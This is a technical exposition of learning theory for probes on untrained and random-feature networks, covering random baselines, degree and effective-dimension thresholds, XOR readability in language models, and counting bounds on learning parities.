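The measured covariance matrix has at most $N$ non-zero eigenvalues, so it already includes the effect of finite width, and the simpler formula applies. The correction is for eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel, such as those calculated with the layer-by-layer rule.

Fitting a probe to the untrained network measures the baseline score directly, while the prediction helps explain it. If the two agree, the eigenvalues and the alignment account for the score, and the formula can also estimate the score for other numbers of training examples. If the fitted probe does much better than predicted, something outside the theory's assumptions may be helping it, such as the same words appearing in the training and held-out sets.

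Sampling error can inflate the measured alignment. With 10,000 labelled inputs and 768 components, each estimated $v_i^2$ is too high by about 1/10,000, so even a shuffled label would seem to have about 8% of its variance on the components. Subtracting 1/10,000 from each estimate removes the bias.

Small eigenvalues are also hard to measure. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, found that the eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix approached their true values slowly in large image networks. They therefore turned to generalised cross-validation, an estimator from the 1970s that needs only the $n$ training examples:

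$$E\approx\frac{\text{training error}}{\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\hat\lambda_i}\Big)^2}.$$

The $\hat\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues measured on the training examples, and $\alpha$ is the ridge penalty. The denominator corrects for how closely the probe fit its training set. Wei and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true error under an assumption about random matrices. The estimate predicts the total error well but does not separate the contributions of eigenvalues and alignment.

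### Tests on real data

Canatar and colleagues tested their formula on handwritten digits, using the tangent kernel of a two-layer network. Telling 0 from 1 took far fewer examples than telling 8 from 9. The two tasks had nearly the same eigenvalues, but the 0-or-1 label had much more of its variance on the leading eigenfunctions. The predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones for both tasks. Simon and colleagues also found good agreement between prediction and measurement on pairs of classes from digit and photograph collections, both for tangent kernels and for fully trained networks 500 units wide.

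The test by Defilippis and colleagues is closer to a probe on an untrained network. They passed 300 images of clothing through a single random layer, fitted only the readout, and varied the width and the ridge penalty. The finite-width formula followed the measured error throughout, including the peak where the number of features equals the number of examples.

In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023), Canatar, Feather and colleagues applied the theory to activations from 516 layers of 32 trained vision networks. They used ridge regression on these activations to predict the firing rates of cells in four areas of the visual cortex in response to images. Predicted errors accounted for 97% of the variation in measured errors for the two later visual areas, which had 3,200 images, and 90% for the two earlier ones, which had 135. The team measured alignment on all the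 images, including the held-out ones, so this tests whether the formula describes the error correctly but is not a forecast made from training data alone.

The same researchers then compared trained networks with randomly initialised ones. Training improved the predictions clearly in three of the four areas and only slightly in V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. They traced the improvement to better alignment between the activations and the cells' responses.

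Wei and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a different way. They worked mainly with tangent features of ResNets, a family of image networks with skip connections. Across several datasets, sizes and penalties, more than 90% of the cross-validation estimates were within 0.09 of the true error. The estimates were accurate for both untrained and trained networks. Training on a large photograph collection made the eigenvalues fall off more slowly, which by itself would raise the error because the available learnability is then spread over more functions. But training also improved alignment, which more than offset this effect. On a task with 100 classes of small photographs, each doubling of the labelled examples lowered the error by about 1% with the untrained features and 8% with the trained ones. Comparing them only at a small $n$ could therefore understate how much training helped.

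None of these tests involves language, and it is unclear whether anyone has applied the formulas to probes on language models. The assumptions are likely to fit text poorly. The derivation treats each eigenfunction as a normal random variable, but an eigenfunction that responds mainly to one rare word is close to zero on nearly all inputs and very large on a few.

### What other random baselines rule out

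Papers on probing often report a "random baseline" that does not use an untrained network. The explanations this baseline can rule out depend on what the researchers randomised.

| Baseline | What is random | Explanation that a low baseline score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Noise vectors | The activations, drawn without regard to the input | The label frequencies and the size of the probe are enough |
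| Shuffled labels | The pairing of labels with inputs | The scoring procedure inflates accuracy for any labels |
| Random direction | The probe's weights | Almost any direction separates the classes |
| Untrained network | The network's weights | The input and the architecture are enough |

Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, labelled 5,088 words and phrases from *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or other. A probe on BERT's last layer reached 94% accuracy, while one on normally distributed noise of the same variance reached 47%. They took the gap as confirmation that BERT encodes narrative information. But the noise contains no information about the text, so the gap combines any contributions from the words themselves, the architecture and training. The noise probe scored below the 70% that always answering "other"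 would give because both probes used class weights that favour rare classes.

Word identity alone could account for much of a probe's accuracy on this task. The 25 examples of causality contain only seven different words, and 17 of the examples are "for" or "therefore". A probe on an untrained copy of BERT could memorise these words, but a probe on noise vectors could not, because two occurrences of "therefore" would have unrelated vectors.

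Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, train probes to predict how two nouns are related, for example whether one names a part of the other. They subtract the score on noise vectors from every result. They describe the noise probes as learning only the distribution of the labels, which is a fair description of what the subtraction removes. To deal with memorised words, they separately keep all forms of a word on the same side of the training/held-out split. This makes an untrained network a much weaker competitor, since its vector for a new noun contains almost no information about the noun's meaning. The network could still pass on similarities between the surrounding words, and subtracting a noise score would not remove their effect.

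The learning-curve formula predicts how a probe will score on shuffled labels. The whole label is noise, so $R^2$ is 1 minus the overfitting factor, or $-0.58$ in the worked example with 400 examples. Accuracy stays at chance when the classes are equally common. Both results hold for any network, trained or not. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) probed language models for whether a set of documents was sufficient, insufficient or contradictory as evidence for answering a question. Accuracy was 0.829 with the real labels and 0.332 with shuffled ones, almost exactly one in three. This is good evidence that the scoring procedure was not faulty, but a probe on an untrained network would also have dropped to one in three, however well it had done on the real labels.

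Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared a probe with random directions in the activations of six trained models. The task was to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, and they scored each direction by the probability that it ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. The probe exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each model, whereas random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. The average for random directions must be 0.5, because reversing a direction turns a score of 0.6 into 0.4 and both versions are equally likely. The result is informative because the individual scores also stayed close to 0.5.

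A random direction is still a weak baseline. Suppose that 768 activations vary equally in all directions and that one direction gives the label perfectly. A random direction typically has a correlation of only about 0.04 with that direction, so it would score close to 0.5 whether or not the network was trained. Benchmark questions and user requests also differ in wording, and a probe fitted to an untrained network's activations could detect those differences.

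Random directions are more useful in experiments that alter activations. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) pushed a model's activations along the direction of a probe, for instance one for whether a person acted intentionally, and recorded whether the model then assigned more or less blame. They compared this with pushes of the same size along random directions and along directions from probes fitted to shuffled labels. If only the real probe's direction shifts the answer as expected, the shift is not just a general effect of disturbing the activations. That is evidence about whether the model uses the information, but it doesn't show how well a probe would have decoded the same label before the model was trained.

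## How width, sample size and input dimension limit a random-feature probe

The learning-curve formula requires all the eigenvalues of the kernel, but when the inputs have no preferred directions, a much simpler rule gives roughly the same answer. The rule depends on the number of labelled examples $n$, the number of features $N$, the input dimension $d$ and the degree of the target. The degree is the largest number of input coordinates multiplied together in any term of the target, so $x_1+x_2$ has degree 1 and XOR, or $x_1x_2$, has degree 2.

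### The degree theorem

Suppose each of the input's $d$ coordinates is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of different coordinates, because the square of any coordinate is 1. There are $\binom dk$ products of $k$ coordinates. With $d=50$, this gives one constant, 50 single coordinates, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

Mei and colleagues proved that a probe on random features learns these products degree by degree. If the smaller of $n$ and $N$ lies between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, the probe learns almost all of the target up to degree $\ell$ and almost nothing above it. For labels without noise,

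$$R^2\approx\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the share of the label's variance on products of exactly $k$ coordinates. The same theorem holds for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, where the polynomials are slightly different.

| Smaller of $n$ and $N$, for $d=50$ | Highest degree learned | Independent polynomials up to that degree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 2,500 | 1 | 51 |
| 2,500 to 125,000 | 2 | 1,276 |
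| 125,000 to 6.25 million | 3 | 20,876 |

In a simulation on the sphere with $d=50$, Mei and colleagues used a target with 40% of its variance in degree 1, 40% in degree 2, and 10% each in degrees 3 and 4. The theorem predicts plateaus in $R^2$ at 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The measured error was still clearly above zero when $n$ and $N$ were both about 125,000. This was expected, because fitting the degree-4 part requires both to exceed $50^4$, or 6.25 million.

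An earlier paper from the same group, *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019), had proved the result on the sphere for two extreme cases, one with unlimited examples and the other with unlimited features, whereas real probes have limited numbers of both.

### Why only the smaller of n and N matters

The number of coefficients is part of the explanation. A probe needs at least 1,276 features to express every polynomial up to degree 2 in 50 inputs, and at least 1,276 examples to determine all the coefficients, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

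The theorem also shows that the larger of $n$ and $N$ hardly affects the error once the two are far enough apart. The activations on the training examples form a table with $n$ rows and $N$ columns, whose entries are $\sigma(x_i\cdot\theta_j/\sqrt d)$ for input $x_i$ and random weights $\theta_j$. Inputs and weights are both random directions in the same $d$-dimensional space, so swapping rows and columns gives a table of the same kind. This matches the simulations, where the errors were symmetric in $n$ and $N$.

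When features far outnumber examples, the high-degree terms act like a ridge penalty. The high-degree parts of any two inputs' activations are almost perpendicular, so they add to each input's similarity to itself but add almost nothing to its similarity to other inputs. A ridge penalty changes the kernel in the same way. As a result, even a probe that fits all the training labels exactly, with no explicit penalty, has an error close to the lowest that any kernel method could reach.

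Rudi and Rosasco had earlier concluded that about $\sqrt n\log n$ random features are enough for $n$ examples, or some 900 features for 10,000 examples. They compared worst-case guarantees for functions with a small norm, at a fixed input dimension. Mei and colleagues instead calculated the error for a given target in high dimension, where the width $N$ has to exceed $n$ before it stops affecting the error.

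The theorem describes a limit in which $d$, $n$ and $N$ all grow, with $n$ and $N$ well inside their intervals and well apart from each other. The nonlinearity must contain terms of every degree up to the one in question. A ReLU without a bias lacks the odd degrees from 3 upwards, but shifting it to $\max(0,t-c)$ with a typical $c\neq0$ restores them. The generalization to other input distributions also requires the leading eigenfunctions to have values of similar size on most inputs. As with the learning-curve formula, rare words in text are likely to violate this condition.

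Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, worked out the missing case, where $n$ and $N$ are similar, for inputs on the sphere. The error peaks at $n=N$, where the probe has just enough features to fit the training labels exactly but may need very large weights to do so.

### A probe with 4,096 features and 5,000 examples

With $d=50$, $N=4{,}096$ and $n=5{,}000$, the theorem does not apply because $N$ and $n$ are too close together. If it did, it would predict an $R^2$ near 1 for targets of degree 1 or 2, and near 0 for a target made only of products of three or more inputs, because the smaller of $N$ and $n$ lies between $50^2$ and $50^3$.

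The finite-width formula from the previous section covers this case. The next table applies it to inputs of $\pm1$, normally distributed weights and the nonlinearity $\max(0,t-0.5)$, which Mei and colleagues used in their simulation. Each target is noiseless and contains products of a single degree. The ridge is $\delta=0.012$, close to the best value for degree 2.

| Degree of target | Theorem | $n=5{,}000$, no ridge | $n=5{,}000$, ridge | $n=100{,}000$, no ridge |
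|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0 | −4.2 | −0.39 | 0.02 |

Without a ridge, the error is multiplied by $1/(1-4096/5000)$, or about 5.5, because $n$ is close to $N$. This pushes the degree-3 score well below 0 and lowers the degree-2 $R^2$ by almost half. The ridge recovers most of the loss for degree 2. A stronger ridge would raise the degree-3 score towards 0, but not above it. With 100,000 examples, the scores are close to those the theorem predicts, and the remaining degree-2 error is due to the limited width.

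A researcher could not credit training for a trained network's $R^2$ of 0.87 on a sum of pairwise products, because an untrained layer of the same width would do as well. The same score on a sum of three-way products would be strong evidence that training contributed, if the inputs really had 50 independent coordinates.

### Effective dimension

Real inputs rarely have independent coordinates. The untrained image networks of the first section reduced about 150,000 pixel values to 4,096 activations. If those values had been independent, a random layer of that width could not have preserved even every linear function of them. But neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so photographs vary strongly in relatively few directions.

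Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, extended the theorem to a simple model of such data. Each input has $d_0$ signal directions with variance $r^2$, where $r>1$, and $d-d_0$ noise directions with variance 1. The label depends only on the signal. The effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\max\!\left(d_0,\;\frac{d}{r^2}\right),$$

and it replaces $d$ in the thresholds for both examples and features. A probe learns degree $\ell$ once both numbers exceed $d_{\text{eff}}^{\,\ell}$ by a sufficient margin.

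The formula makes sense because the kernel compares whole inputs. The total variance is about $r^2d_0+d$. Dividing it by the variance of one signal direction gives $d_0+d/r^2$, the number of directions of that size that would account for all the variation. This sum is at most twice its larger term. When the signal directions are strong, the noise has little influence on the kernel, so the probe behaves almost as if its inputs contained only the signal.

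The dimensions in the following example, $d=1{,}024$ and $d_0=16$, come from the simulations by Ghorbani and colleagues.

| Signal variance $r^2$ | Effective dimension | Threshold for degree 2 | Threshold for degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 1.07 billion |
| 8 | 128 | 16,384 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

A stronger signal therefore reduces the resources needed to learn pairwise products by a factor of 4,096, even though the label is the same function of the signal in all three rows.

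Ghorbani and colleagues fitted a degree-4 target with about a million examples and varied the width and the signal strength. The error of random features depended heavily on signal strength, but the curves for different strengths nearly coincided when plotted against $\log N/\log d_{\text{eff}}$. Networks with trained hidden weights had lower errors and were much less sensitive to signal strength, because training can find the signal directions even when the signal is weak.

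Random features, kernels and a trained two-layer network had similar accuracy on small pictures of clothing. Most of the variation in these pictures is in coarse patterns of light and dark, and the labels depend mainly on the same patterns. Adding noise to the fine detail spread the variation over more directions. Accuracy on random features then fell quickly, while the trained network's accuracy fell much less.

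In a second test, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the coarse patterns with random noise of the same mean and covariance, so the label depended only on the fine detail. Tangent kernels again lost accuracy much faster than the corresponding trained networks, both on the clothing pictures and on small colour photographs. A low effective dimension therefore helps only if the label is well aligned with the directions in which the inputs vary most.

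### The XOR of unrelated features in language models

In 2024, Marks's experiments on LLaMA-2-13B started a discussion about whether language models make pairwise products of features readable even when those products aren't useful. Another researcher had suggested that a model that linearly represents two features may well represent their XOR too. Marks found this implausible and set out to disprove it.

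Marks put "Alice:" before half of the statements about cities and "Bob:" before the rest, then fitted probes to the layer 14 activations at the final full stop. The features were the name, the presence of "not", and whether the statement was true. A probe for the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which is true when exactly one of them appears, was almost perfectly accurate on held-out statements, although this information has no obvious use. Probes for the other XORs that Marks tried were also almost perfectly accurate, including one for pairs of unrelated words added to the end of generated text. When Marks averaged the activations of plain and negated statements separately and subtracted each group's average from that group, probes could no longer detect "not" but could still detect its XORs with the other features.

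Marks was surprised for two reasons. First, a model that made the XOR of every combination of its features readable would have exponentially many readable XORs. Second, probes should generalise badly. If "not" is absent from all the training examples, a probe trained to detect truth could instead learn the XOR of truth and "not", because the two match on every example. They have opposite values when "not" appears.

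Marks used the copy of the model with shuffled weights to test whether random computation could explain the result. The name and "not" were still readable there, but the probe for their XOR did not beat 75%. OR has that accuracy because it matches XOR in three of the four cases, differing only when both features are present. A linear function of the two features can therefore reach 75% without any new computation, but fitting may not find it. If the four cases are equally common and only the two features are readable, logistic regression has its lowest loss with both weights at zero, which leaves accuracy at 50%. Marks concluded that the result was not a chance product of a random network.

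One participant in the discussion tried a simpler network that passed $\pm1$ inputs through ten random ReLU blocks with skip connections. XOR was not decodable when all the coordinates were independent, but it became decodable when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter list.

### How redundancy makes XOR readable

Effective dimension explains the difference. Suppose that the input contains $m$ copies of $k$ independent coordinates, so that $d=km$. For two inputs made from the short lists $u$ and $v$,

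$$\frac{x\cdot y}{d}=\frac{m\,(u\cdot v)}{mk}=\frac{u\cdot v}{k}.$$

The layer-by-layer rule for wide random networks implies that the kernel depends only on this number and the inputs' norms. The effective dimension is therefore $k$, no matter how many coordinates the copies add to the input.

Skip connections also fix the number of activations, because each block's output must have the same length as its input. A probe on an input of length $d$ therefore has $N=d$ features. If the coordinates are independent, $N$ is far below the number of pairwise products, which is about $d^2/2$, and more training examples cannot help. If the input is $m$ copies of $k$ independent coordinates, the probe has $km$ features for about $k^2/2$ different products, so it can have enough once $m$ exceeds about $k/2$. For example, an input of 1,000 independent coordinates has 499,500 pairwise products, while an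 input of the same length made of 50 copies of 20 coordinates has only 190 different products.

The same reasoning predicts Marks's result on the shuffled copy. At the final full stop, the activations depend on the names of many cities and countries, which random attention mixes together, so "Alice" and "not" are two of many sources of variation. If each accounted for 1% of the variance, the effective dimension would be about 100 and their XOR would need about 10,000 examples, but Marks had 2,400. If each accounted for 5%, the effective dimension would be 20 and the XOR would need about 400 examples. These shares are illustrative because Marks did not report the actual ones for the shuffled copy.

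In the trained model, "not" lay mainly along the first principal component of the activations and the name along the third. Because both features were prominent, their products would be comparatively easy for a probe to read even if the layers in between mixed them at random. Their XOR became visible only from about the sixth component onwards, as expected for a weaker product of two strong features. The shuffled copy is therefore not a decisive control, since it cannot show whether XOR was readable because the model learned to compute it or because training made the original features prominent. Shuffling removes both.

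### Useful computation or side effect

The rival view is that models learn to compute such combinations because they are useful. For example, the XOR of the presence of "not" with the truth of the underlying claim gives the truth of the whole sentence. A model might also compute many combinations in its early layers, before it is clear which ones the later layers will use. This explanation is less plausible for the XOR of two arbitrary words, unless the model has learned to combine features in general.

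Marks leaned towards a third explanation, in which the model computes many useful features that happen to correlate slightly with "both are present", and the probe adds up these weak signals. Others suggested interference. If two features share attention heads or units, the activations for one differ slightly depending on whether the other is present, and a probe can detect the difference.

If XORs are side effects, XORs of more features should be weaker. Each additional feature raises the degree by one and multiplies the required examples and width by about the effective dimension. If a model instead computes a particular XOR because it is useful, that XOR could be prominent regardless of its degree. Experiments on XORs of three or four unrelated features could help distinguish these explanations, but Marks tested only pairs.

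Results from other models were less clear, and XORs of arbitrary features are evidently not readable in every model and layer. One participant could read a name and the sentiment of a product review with over 90% accuracy each, but could read their XOR with at most 75% accuracy. Another followed the small model Pythia-70M through training and found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer at step 16,000.

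Later theory showed that random layers can make pairwise combinations readable at a surprisingly small width if the features are sparse. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, considered $m$ features valued 0 or 1, with at most a fixed number $s$ equal to 1 at a time. They proved that the activations of a random ReLU layer almost certainly allow a linear readout of the AND of every pair with an error below $\varepsilon$. The required width grows only as a power of $\log m$, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. Since

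$$a\oplus b=a+b-2(a\wedge b),$$

XOR is readable as well wherever the two single features are.

The readout gives positive weight to units whose random weights for the two features have the same sign, and negative weight to the others. If the random weights have unit variance and only one feature is active, both groups have an average activation of 0.40, so their contributions cancel. When both features are active, weights of the same sign add and weights of opposite sign partly cancel, so the average activation is 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second. Other active features add noise, which averages out over many units.

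This result is compatible with the degree theorem because sparse inputs are far from uniform and the two theorems measure success differently. If exactly 3 of 100 features are active, a given pair is active together in only about one in 1,650 inputs (0.06%). If the readout were off by 0.1 on every input, a threshold at 0.5 would still classify every input correctly, but the squared error would be about 16 times the variance of the label, so $R^2$ would be about −15. The theorem of Hänni and colleagues also proves only that suitable readout weights exist. Because the pair is so rarely active, a probe might need many examples to find those weights.

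Newgas (2025), *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute the AND of all pairs among 100 sparse inputs. Freezing the first layer at random values produced a similar pattern of readout weights, and training that layer improved the loss only by a constant factor. In the trained circuit, the readout for XOR needed larger weights than the readout for a single feature. The largest total weight on any one group of units was 13.3 for XOR and 4 for the single feature. Training a probe with the usual penalty on squared weights would therefore favour the single feature when both fit the training examples equally well. This answers much of Marks's worry about generalisation.

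The eigenvalues show how far this preference goes. Let $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_\oplus$ be the eigenvalues of a feature and of its XOR with a second feature that never changes in the training set. If no other features matter, the probe with the smallest weights that fits the labels divides its prediction between the two in proportion to their eigenvalues. When the second feature changes, the XOR part reverses, and the share of the original prediction that remains is

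$$\frac{\lambda_a-\lambda_\oplus}{\lambda_a+\lambda_\oplus}.$$

If the eigenvalues are equal, nothing remains and accuracy falls to 50%. If they are 0.25 and 0.091, as for the four corners of the XOR square, 47% remains and accuracy stays at 100%. Marks's truth probe worked well on "Bob" statements after training only on "Alice" statements, but much less well on negated statements after training on plain ones. The XOR of truth with "not" may therefore have been more prominent than the XOR of truth with the name, which would fit the view that models strengthen the combinations they can use.

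## Functions that random features cannot represent efficiently

The degree theorem describes random layers in the limit of high dimension. A simpler argument applies at any size and to any fixed set of $N$ features, random or not. It shows that no such set can accurately represent more than a few members of a large family of unrelated targets.

### The counting bound

Two targets are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over the inputs. Let $f_1,\dots,f_M$ be mutually orthogonal targets, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sums of $N$ features form a space of at most $N$ dimensions, so perpendicular functions $e_1,\dots,e_r$ with mean square 1 and $r\le N$ span it. With unlimited examples, the best score that a probe can reach on target $f_i$ is

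$$R_i^2=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\langle f_i,e_j\rangle^2,$$

where $\langle f,e\rangle$ is the average of $f(x)e(x)$ over the inputs. Adding these scores over all the targets and swapping the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}R_i^2=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\langle f_i,e_j\rangle^2\Big)\le r\le N.$$

The bracket is the part of $e_j$'s mean square that lies on the targets, so it cannot exceed 1. The probe therefore explains at most $N/M$ of the variance on average. The probe's offset does not help, because the targets have mean 0.

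The number of training examples sets the same kind of limit. A ridge probe's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to its $n$ training inputs, so the probe's average score is also at most $n/M$, even at infinite width.

Parities are the standard family for this argument. A parity is the product of a set of $k$ inputs valued $\pm1$. When the inputs are independent and both values are equally likely, any two different parities are orthogonal, because when they are multiplied, each shared input squares to 1 and the product of the remaining inputs averages to zero. The table shows the bound for parities of $k$ out of 30 bits and a probe with 768 features. Its last column converts $R^2$ to accuracy using the rough bell-curve conversion given earlier.

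| $k$ | Number of parities | Highest possible average $R^2$ | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | no limit | no limit |
| 3 | 4,060 | 19% | 69% |
| 4 | 27,405 | 2.8% | 57% |
| 5 | 142,506 | 0.54% | 53% |
| 6 | 593,775 | 0.13% | 51% |

At $k=2$ there are fewer parities than features, so the bound rules nothing out. The other rows are upper bounds, and a real random layer should fall below 19% at $k=3$ because much of its capacity goes to products of one or two inputs.

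### From the average to each parity

An average of 0.13% would still allow a few parities to score 100%, but no parity has a higher expected score than the others when the first layer is fully connected with independent, identically distributed weights. Shuffling the input coordinates then has the same effect as shuffling the columns of the weight matrix, and every shuffled matrix is as likely as the original. All parities of $k$ bits therefore have the same expected score, which must be at most $N/M$. A particular draw of the weights can still give a particular parity a high score, but at $k=6$ the probability that the probe explains more than 10% of a given parity's variance is at most 1.3%.

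Convolutional layers lack this symmetry. Filters that each cover three neighbouring bits could express all 28 parities of three neighbours exactly. The average over all 4,060 parities would then be at least 0.7%, well within the bound, but a researcher who tested only neighbouring bits would see perfect scores. Choosing the target at random restores the symmetry, so that the expected score of any fixed set of features is at most $N/M$, whatever the architecture.

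The counting bound concerns only what a weighted sum of features can express, so it does not depend on any unproved conjecture about computational hardness. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) describes a common belief that learning a parity of $k$ out of $d$ bits from slightly noisy labels takes a number of steps that grows as $d$ raised to a power proportional to $k$. Several cryptographic schemes depend on this belief being true, but the counting bound would hold even if someone found a fast algorithm. Without noise, a fast algorithm already exists. If the bits are written as 0 and 1, the label is the sum of the chosen bits modulo 2, and solving linear equations identifies them from little more than 30 examples.

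Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) generalize the argument in *Approximate is Good Enough*. They define the probabilistic dimension complexity of a family of targets as the smallest $N$ for which some method of drawing $N$ features at random gives an expected error below a set tolerance on every target in the family. For $M$ orthogonal targets, an $R^2$ of $s$ requires at least $sM$ features. Explaining half the variance of every parity of 30 bits, for all values of $k$, would therefore take at least about 537 million features. The theorem also covers nearly orthogonal targets, with a weaker bound.

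These results bound $R^2$, but accuracy is harder to bound. Suppose a probe's prediction always has the right sign but is 1,000 times larger on one input in 1,000 than on the others. Its accuracy is 100%, but its $R^2$ is only 0.4% after the best rescaling. Kamath and colleagues showed that a comparably strong bound on accuracy for an explicit family would settle a long-standing problem about the size of certain logic circuits. The accuracies in the table are therefore estimates, not proven bounds.

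Limiting the size of the probe's weights gives a firmer result. The hinge loss, a common classification loss, is $\max(0,\,1-y\hat y)$, so a probe that always answers 0 has a loss of 1. Suppose the feature vectors have length at most 1 and the probe's weight vector has length at most 10. A theorem stated by Barak and colleagues then implies that 768 features leave an expected hinge loss above 0.64 on at least one parity of 6 out of 30 bits.

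### A single ReLU unit

The same reasoning applies to smooth inputs. In the theorem of Yehudai and Shamir, the $d$ inputs are independent standard normal variables and the target is one ReLU unit, $\max(0,\,w^*\cdot x+b^*)$, where $w^*$ has length $d^3$. The features may be any functions of a random linear transformation of the input, including the units of a deep untrained network, provided that they are not exponentially large. For some bias $b^*$ and every direction of $w^*$, a random draw of the features almost certainly has the following property. If a combination $\sum_i a_i\varphi_i(x)$ comes within a mean squared error of $1/50$ of the target, then

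$$N\cdot\max_i|a_i|\;\ge\;\frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4}$$

for a positive constant $c$. Either the number of features or the size of the coefficients must grow exponentially with $d$.

The proof uses a harder target, a zigzag wave $\psi(w\cdot x)$ that is a sum of $6d^2+1$ ReLU units sharing one direction $w$ of length $d$.

1. The wave oscillates many times over the typical range of $w\cdot x$, so waves in different directions are almost orthogonal. As with parities, a fixed function cannot correlate with many of them. Its average squared correlation with the wave, over all directions, is exponentially small in $d$.
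2. A sum of $N$ features with coefficients of moderate size therefore has almost no correlation with the wave in a typical direction. The wave's mean square is at least $1/6$, so the error stays close to that.
3. If random features could approximate each of the $6d^2+1$ ReLU units closely with small coefficients, adding up the approximations would reproduce the wave. They must therefore fail on at least one unit, and its bias gives $b^*$.
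4. Rotating the inputs changes neither their distribution nor that of the random weights, so the result for one direction of $w$ holds for every direction. Rescaling the unit then gives the stated length and error.

Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the coefficients was unnecessary. Kamath and colleagues proved this by showing that some unit in the family requires exponentially many features, whatever the coefficients. Gradient methods, by contrast, readily learn a single ReLU unit with normally distributed inputs, although most proofs assume the unit has no bias.

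The theorem is weaker for probing than it sounds. A weight vector of length $d^3$ gives the target a variance of order $d^6$ unless the bias is extreme, so an error of $1/50$ is a tiny fraction of that variance. A ReLU unit is easy to fit when success is measured by $R^2$. When its bias is zero, 73% of its variance is linear in the inputs and another 23% has degree 2, so random features that fit everything up to degree 2 reach an $R^2$ of about 0.97. The zigzag wave would be a much better test, because random features with moderate coefficients explain almost none of its variance.

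### What gradient training can learn

The counting bound does not apply to gradient training, because the features it learns depend on the target. The network has to represent only the parity that produces the labels, which a few units can do. The difficulty is finding which inputs that parity depends on.

Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, chose data that make this easier. In half of their examples, the bits are independent. In the other half, the $k$ relevant bits are all equal, and since $k$ is odd, the label equals each of them. A relevant bit therefore predicts the label with 75% accuracy over the whole data set, while an irrelevant bit does no better than chance. The first gradient step puts large weights on the relevant bits. Some hidden units then depend almost entirely on the sum of those bits, which determines the parity, and later steps fit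 the output weights. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that on such data, some units need no further improvement after the first step.

On the same data, fixed features with bounded output weights cannot get their hinge loss much below $1/2$ for every parity unless the number of features is exponential in $k$. The guarantee for training assumes gradients computed over the whole distribution, and *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) notes that it does not extend to arbitrarily small error. Ignoring constants, at $k=3$ the error bound becomes meaningful only with more than $10^{16}$ input bits. The comparison proves that the two methods scale differently, but not that training works at realistic sizes.

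Barak and colleagues supply that evidence in experiments with independent and evenly distributed bits. They trained 15 network configurations on parities of 2, 3 or 4 out of 10, 20 or 30 bits. For every combination of configuration, parity size and input length, with a suitable learning rate, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps. One configuration had only ten ReLU units, but ten fixed features could explain at most 0.04% of the variance of a parity of 4 out of 30 bits, averaged over all such parities.

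Accuracy typically stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly, but the weights were improving throughout. The gradient for the weight on input $x_i$ depends on the average of $y\,x_i$ over the inputs that activate the unit. This product is a parity of $k-1$ bits if $x_i$ is relevant, because $x_i$ cancels from the label, and a parity of $k+1$ bits otherwise. Whether a unit is active depends slightly more on the shorter parity, so the relevant weights receive slightly larger gradients, and training amplifies the difference. Barak and colleagues proved convergence for two-layer ReLU networks only when $k$ is even, the initial weights are $\pm1$, and each step uses on the order of $d^k$ examples. In their experiments, normally distributed weights and single-example steps worked as well.

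Later theory reduced the number of examples needed. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) credit Kou and colleagues (2024) with a proof that gradient training learns a parity of $k$ out of $d$ bits from about $d^{k-1}$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For three out of 1,000 bits, that is on the order of a million examples. By the counting bound, a kernel method needs at least 83 million examples to explain half the variance of an average parity of this kind.

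Labels that contain simpler terms are easier still. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of three relevant inputs:

$$h_1=z_1z_2z_3,\qquad h_2=z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3.$$

Any method that fits a linear readout on fixed features needs on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn $h_1$ or $h_2$. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent can learn $h_2$, but not $h_1$, from a number of examples proportional to $d$. It learns $z_1$ first because no other input correlates with the label on its own. Once the units respond to $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ provides a useful gradient for learning $z_2$, and then $z_3$ follows. In general, learning from a number of examples proportional to $d$ requires an ordering of the terms in which each adds at most one new input. Such an ordering exists for $z_1+z_1z_2+z_2z_3$ but not for $z_1+z_1z_2+z_3z_4$.

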